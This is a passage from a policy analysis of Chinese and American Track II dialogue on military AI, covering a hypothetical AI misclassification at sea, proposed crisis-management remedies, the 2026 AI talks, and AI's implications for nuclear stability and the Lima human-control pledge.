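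CISS published only an outline of the scenario, so this example is hypothetical. A warship's software, trained on images that included few local fishing boats, classifies one as an attack craft (initiation). The officer on duty has a minute to decide, trusts the software and opens fire (action). The shells sink the boat and kill its crew (effect). The boat's home country sends warships and drones to the area, and their software may misread the next encounter (response).

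The example shows a gap in Sisson's model. Her initiation phase covers technical failures and government decisions, but a decision-support system cannot fire, so its mistake can kill people only if an officer trusts the result. The China–Europe group did list overreliance on AI recommendations among its risks, and Sun asked for more attention to how people and machines work together.

Brookings defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of military activity that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant, or provokes a response that does. Escalation is intentional if the state meant to cross the threshold or provoke such a response, and unintentional if it did not mean to or did not foresee that it would. The sinking would count as unintentional escalation because the government did not mean to kill foreign fishermen, even though the officer fired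 on purpose.

The other country cannot see that difference and knows only that a foreign warship has killed its citizens. Xiao warned in September 2026 that governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. The Brookings glossary calls the result an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". One form arises when governments doubt that they can tell which of their own moves will escalate the crisis, or whether the other side's moves are intentional.

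### Would the proposed remedies help?

The China–Europe group wanted to slow down AI-assisted decisions, especially at critical stages. In this case a delay could save the crew, but only if the officer used it to get new information, such as by radioing the boat or sending a drone to look at it.

There is often time for such a check. A boat traveling at 40 knots takes about eight minutes to cover ten kilometers. A missile flying near the speed of sound covers that distance in about half a minute, so a ship that waits may not survive. The experts acknowledged that urgent situations leave little room for careful judgment and that commanders must balance speed against safety. They did not say which stages are critical or how long a pause should be. A navy will also be reluctant to slow down if it thinks its rival will not.

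Advance notice would help less. Sun wants states to announce deployments of military AI beforehand and report on operations afterwards, while Kahl's proposal covers only exercises. If the boat's home country already knew that the warship used AI to identify vessels, it might more readily believe the shooting was an accident. But notice would not correct the software, and that country could not easily check whether the announcement was complete. Kahl also suggests that both countries promise to require human approval for any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters. The shot would have met that requirement, since an officer approved it.

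Qi's proposal applies after the shooting. Qi wants a communication channel with a narrow purpose, which is to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". The two sides would not try to resolve the whole crisis or settle who was to blame. They would quickly exchange a few facts:

- when the incident happened and what it affected
- how confident they are about who or what caused it
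- any signs that someone had fed the system false signals
- what they have done to stop the problem from spreading

In the case of the sunken boat, the most useful fact would be whether other warships use the same software. If they do, more fishermen are in danger, and the navy can say that it has told those ships to stop relying on the software's classifications. This would give the other country some evidence that no wider attack was under way. Leaving blame aside also helps officials reply quickly, because they can report what they know before lawyers and investigators finish their work.

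A state that sank the boat deliberately could use the channel to call it a software error, and the facts on Qi's list would be hard to check from outside. An honest government might also hesitate to use the channel, because describing the fault would show its rival how to fool the system. Kahl adds that both sides must protect official channels against faked voices and messages. Even with these problems, Qi's idea is the most useful of the three for limiting the consequences, while a well-used pause has the best chance of preventing the deaths.

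### The official talks

The two governments have started to discuss AI, but probably not this kind of accident. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun described the Geneva meeting of May 2024 as making AI "a standing item" in official dialogue. That overstates the meeting's effect, given the long gap that followed.

After Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI, officials first discussed it during trade talks in the United States that September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House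 named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

When a journalist asked on 8 October about the date of the first meeting and who would attend, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson referred the question to "the competent department" without naming it, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Officials have met at least once, in September, but Bessent's statement does not establish whether they held the November round.

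Neither Xinhua nor the Commerce Ministry mentioned military AI. The phrase "AI-related incidents" could include a warship's mistake, but a channel run by economic officials would be of little use unless those officials could quickly reach the armed forces.

CISS scholars disagree about how hard to push for military talks. Xiao recommended emergency contact points between relevant agencies three weeks before the governments announced their incident channel. Xiao's list of issues for these contacts includes cyber incidents and critical infrastructure failures but does not specifically mention weapons. In the 2026 collection, Sun advises building on principles the two countries already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". This is more cautious than his reply to Sisson, in which he called for notice of deployments and joint crisis simulations. Qi wants the governments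 to make military AI a core subject of their security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons.

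## What do CISS scholars say about AI and nuclear weapons?

CISS scholars worry that AI could help one country find and destroy another's nuclear weapons. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to hit back. To help their missiles survive, countries put them in hardened silos, move them around on trucks or hide them in submarines. If both sides can retaliate, neither has much to gain by attacking first.

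In the 2026 essay, Qi explains how AI could upset this balance. Better reconnaissance and strike technology would improve the stronger country's chances of finding and hitting the weaker country's nuclear forces, and the stronger country might be tempted to try. The weaker country, doubting that its weapons would survive, could "in theory" face a "use it or lose it" dilemma.

Zhu made a similar argument in 2021, when he expected AI to improve reconnaissance data collection, target recognition and the effectiveness of strikes. He returned to the subject with three co-authors, including Chen Qi, a deputy director of CISS, in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023). They cite a RAND report on how AI could help a country detect, track and target its rival's nuclear forces, and write that a country relying on retaliation might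 then have to choose between launching first and accepting defeat. None of them says which country is weaker, but China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States.

### How much would AI have to find?

The argument depends on AI being able to find nearly everything. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers on trucks, and its rival has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten survive, and if the chances are independent, the probability that none survives is about 1 in 38,000. At 99 percent, one survives on average, and the probability that none does rises to about 37 percent. The rival would need to be almost perfect before an attack looked safe, and even then a single surviving missile could destroy a city. The chances may not be independent, however, because one software flaw could hide dozens of launchers and one breakthrough could expose them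 all.

There is little evidence that AI has come close to this. In both 2021 and 2023, Zhu supported the claim that AI can find missile silos by citing a study of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites, not silos. Silos also stay in one place, so they are much easier to find than mobile launchers or submarines. Neither Zhu nor Qi offers evidence that AI can track those, although the PLA's requests for software to track underwater targets show that it hopes AI will be of some help at sea.

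Zhu and colleagues suggest that the weaker country could also respond by attacking its rival's sensors, feeding them false data generated by AI, or using other kinds of deception, such as decoys. Suppose the country adds 300 decoys that its rival cannot tell from the 100 real launchers. A rival with 200 weapons could hit only half of the 400 objects, so about 50 launchers would survive. Zhu and colleagues concede that such measures make a country harder to predict. An attack on sensors could easily look like the start of a war.

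Zhu and his co-authors also report the opposite view, that AI could make nuclear war less likely. Better intelligence might help rivals understand each other's intentions, AI could help monitor nuclear sites, and a country that knows its silos are visible can strengthen them. Zhu and his co-authors doubt that either side will persuade the other soon, because both argue mostly from theory and have done little empirical research.

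The "use it or lose it" argument has another weakness, which neither Zhu nor Qi discusses. If the stronger country has many more weapons, a first strike by the weaker one would leave most of them intact and provoke devastating retaliation. Striking first makes sense only if leaders are convinced that an attack is coming. A frightened government has less drastic options, such as building more missiles or preparing to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an incoming attack. But launching on warning is dangerous too, since leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

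The two sides of the dialogue also use "strategic stability" somewhat differently. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American team defines it as "an impermanent condition" in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force first. This definition covers both conventional and nuclear war, but two countries could meet it and still fight a war by accident, because an accident does not require a rational incentive. Qi connects the term more closely with nuclear deterrence, but also treats misjudgment and manipulated information as threats to stability. Some other Chinese scholars define it much more broadly, including economic ties and political trust.

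### Bad advice, cyberattacks and bombers

AI could mislead leaders even if they alone decide whether to launch. Qi fears that in a crisis they will rely too much on AI, or on advisers who do, when the algorithms are biased, the data are poor or an enemy has interfered. Zhu and colleagues describe how an enemy could corrupt a system's training data so that it later gives false reconnaissance reports. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, AI throughout the command network may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. A president could then make the final decision personally but rely on a warning that software produced and choose from options that software selected.

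Zhu thought AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems were more dangerous than bad advice, but he gave them only one sentence in the 2021 report. Earlier that year, Lu Chuanying had worked with Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021) on a report about the wider problem of cyber operations and nuclear command, for the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment. They consulted Xu Weidi, who later joined the CISS glossary group. The victim of an intrusion into a warning network may be unable to tell whether the hackers are spying on the network or preparing to disable it. AI could make such intrusions faster and more frequent, leaving the victim less time to work out their purpose.

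Zhu's third concern is AI on aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs. American officials have promised to keep humans in control of launch decisions, but Zhu accuses the US military of deliberately avoiding the question of AI upgrades to nuclear-capable platforms such as the B-2 bomber.

Zhu has found a real gap, but the upgrades do not break the American promise, because a B-2 with better targeting software still needs a human order to drop a nuclear bomb. The upgrades matter more for the second-strike argument, because they could make the bomber better at destroying an enemy's missiles. Zhu contrasts American conduct with a 2019 report to members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which China described its nuclear forces as absolutely safe and reliable and mentioned training its personnel in responsibility. The report is weak evidence of restraint on AI, since general assurances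 about safety do not show which aircraft or missiles will use AI.

China also has dual-capable weapons, including the DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Sun argues in the joint paper with Sisson that it is often technically impossible to tell nuclear from conventional delivery systems, because both kinds of mission use the same missiles, bombers and satellite links. He thinks attempts to separate them could be impractical or even counterproductive. He wants governments to get better at judging in real time what an activated system is for, by combining data from different sensors and sharing a picture of events.

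Sun is right about the problem, but his solution would be hard to carry out because two rivals would have to share sensor data in a crisis, when each has the most reason to hide it. Better software also cannot detect what kind of warhead a missile carries. It could estimate the likely type from the missile's location and past exercises, but leaders might treat the estimate as fact.

### Where the promise of human control came from

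Presidents Xi and Biden met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. (Qi's essay dates the statement to December.) In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion of American policy, one speaker declined to call the statement an agreement because the two governments had put the same sentence into separate accounts of the meeting. But Xiao considers it a valuable precedent because it shows that the two countries can agree on a question of survival despite their rivalry.

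The US part of the promise predates the dialogue with CISS. On 25 September 2019, before the first round of talks, General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's AI center, said publicly that humans would keep control of nuclear launch decisions. In 2021, a US national commission recommended restricting AI in such decisions. In 2022, according to SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control of "all actions critical" to nuclear decisions. The talks therefore did not give Washington the idea, but they may have helped persuade Beijing.

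CISS writers discussed the idea early. In December 2021, Zhu reported that scholars' frameworks for controlling military AI generally banned its use in nuclear weapons. Chinese and American experts had presented several frameworks at a forum at Tsinghua ten days earlier. In 2023, he and his co-authors suggested that the Chinese and American governments might agree not to hand command and control of nuclear weapons to AI. Their suggestion came 20 months before the leaders' statement in Lima and was worded more broadly, since the statement covers only the decision to use the weapons.

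People connected with the dialogue have claimed more. Kahl's claim rests on the timing, while Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of the talks with laying the groundwork for the leaders' decision. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, attributed the progress to the glossary. The glossary is unlikely to have been the cause, because the teams had published it less than three months before the leaders met in Lima and the American version has no entry on nuclear command. Qi writes that Track II talks in general have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example.

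The account in ChinaTalk gives more weight to ordinary diplomacy. The American government spent "a couple of years" seeking a Chinese statement after the United States, Britain and France had made theirs. CISS may still have contributed, since it does research for the Foreign Ministry and could have explained the idea to Chinese officials in advance. The published record does not show whether officials took the idea from the scholars or already had it in mind when the scholars discussed it.

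The promise may also have been easy to make. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up control over nuclear decisions, and only Xi, as chairman of China's Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch. At the 2025 Brookings webinar, Schneider argued that the longer-term danger comes when leaders believe AI is good enough to trust with strategic decisions, even if it is not. The promise might be useful if that belief spreads.

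### What should come after Lima?

The Lima statement covers only the last and most obvious step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, point out that it does not apply to AI elsewhere in nuclear command, which both countries are exploring. This fits Qi's 2025 distinction between risks that are easy to identify and those that arise from complex interactions. It is much harder to assess the danger of using software to filter radar signals, rank threats or choose which reports reach a commander than the danger of letting a machine launch missiles.

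Sun would weigh the possible benefits of AI in NC3 rather than ban it completely. Sun wants China and the United States to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into the steps of deployment and decision-making, identify the risks at each step, and agree on red lines.

Some Americans also oppose a complete ban. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to be very useful there. But Sun does not name the benefits he has in mind or propose any red lines. One possible red line would forbid AI from declaring that an attack is under way unless people have checked the raw data from at least two types of sensor. AI could still search the data for signs of a launch. Rules this specific would make Sun's approach more persuasive.

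Sun also wants other nuclear powers, "such as the U.K., France, and Russia", to adopt the principle of human control, and wants to take it to the United Nations. Britain and France had already committed to it in 2022, so Russia's commitment is the important one still missing. Jiang (2026), in *What is nuclear order?*, prefers separate bilateral talks among China, Russia and the United States that cover both nuclear weapons and new technology. Sun would also extend the principle to other "strategic systems", but he leaves it to Track II talks to define them.

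Kahl proposes a different addition to Lima, a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3. The pledge would directly address the cyberattacks that worried Zhu. But the victim of an attack may be unable to tell whether the attackers used AI, and an attack without AI could be just as dangerous. A pledge against any interference with NC3 would be simpler and stronger. The two countries would still have to decide whether spying counts as interference, and neither is likely to give up spying.

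Qi puts more emphasis on promises never to use nuclear weapons first, including a mutual one. China has had such a policy since 1964 and the United States has not. A believable American promise would reduce Chinese fears of a nuclear first strike, but the United States could still attack Chinese launchers with conventional missiles or drones, which AI might make easier. If that happened, China would have to decide whether to keep its own promise while losing the weapons it needed to retaliate.

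Outside CISS, Ding and Jiang blame Washington in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025) for extending AI from conventional to nuclear weapons in pursuit of military superiority, and they want China to build up its own military AI. Whether this would make either country safer depends on what China builds. Software that helps it hide launchers would make it surer of being able to retaliate and reduce the pressure to launch early, but software that helps it find American submarines would give the United States the same fear that Zhu and Qi describe.

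### Could anyone check?

All these promises are hard to verify because Kahl's doubts about inspecting military AI apply even more strongly to nuclear command. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, according to the Arms Control Association, and engineers could change the software the day after inspectors left. Saalman (2026) found in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that governments have not even stated their nuclear AI policies clearly in public.

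Sun expects little openness about nuclear weapons in the near future. This makes his own plan harder, because studying each step in a real command system would require details that both militaries keep secret. Experts could start with an imaginary country's system, much as Schneider's scenarios did not specify whose weapon had failed. Lu cited cyberspace as a warning, because governments agreed on norms of behavior there but could not easily verify compliance, and ended up accusing each other of violations.

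An unverified promise can still have some effect inside a government. An officer who objects to an automated launch system can say that the president has ruled it out. China and the United States could also describe which people must act before a launch and let each other's experts ask questions, without revealing any code. That would make the Lima promise more believable, but it would not show how much those people rely on their software's output.
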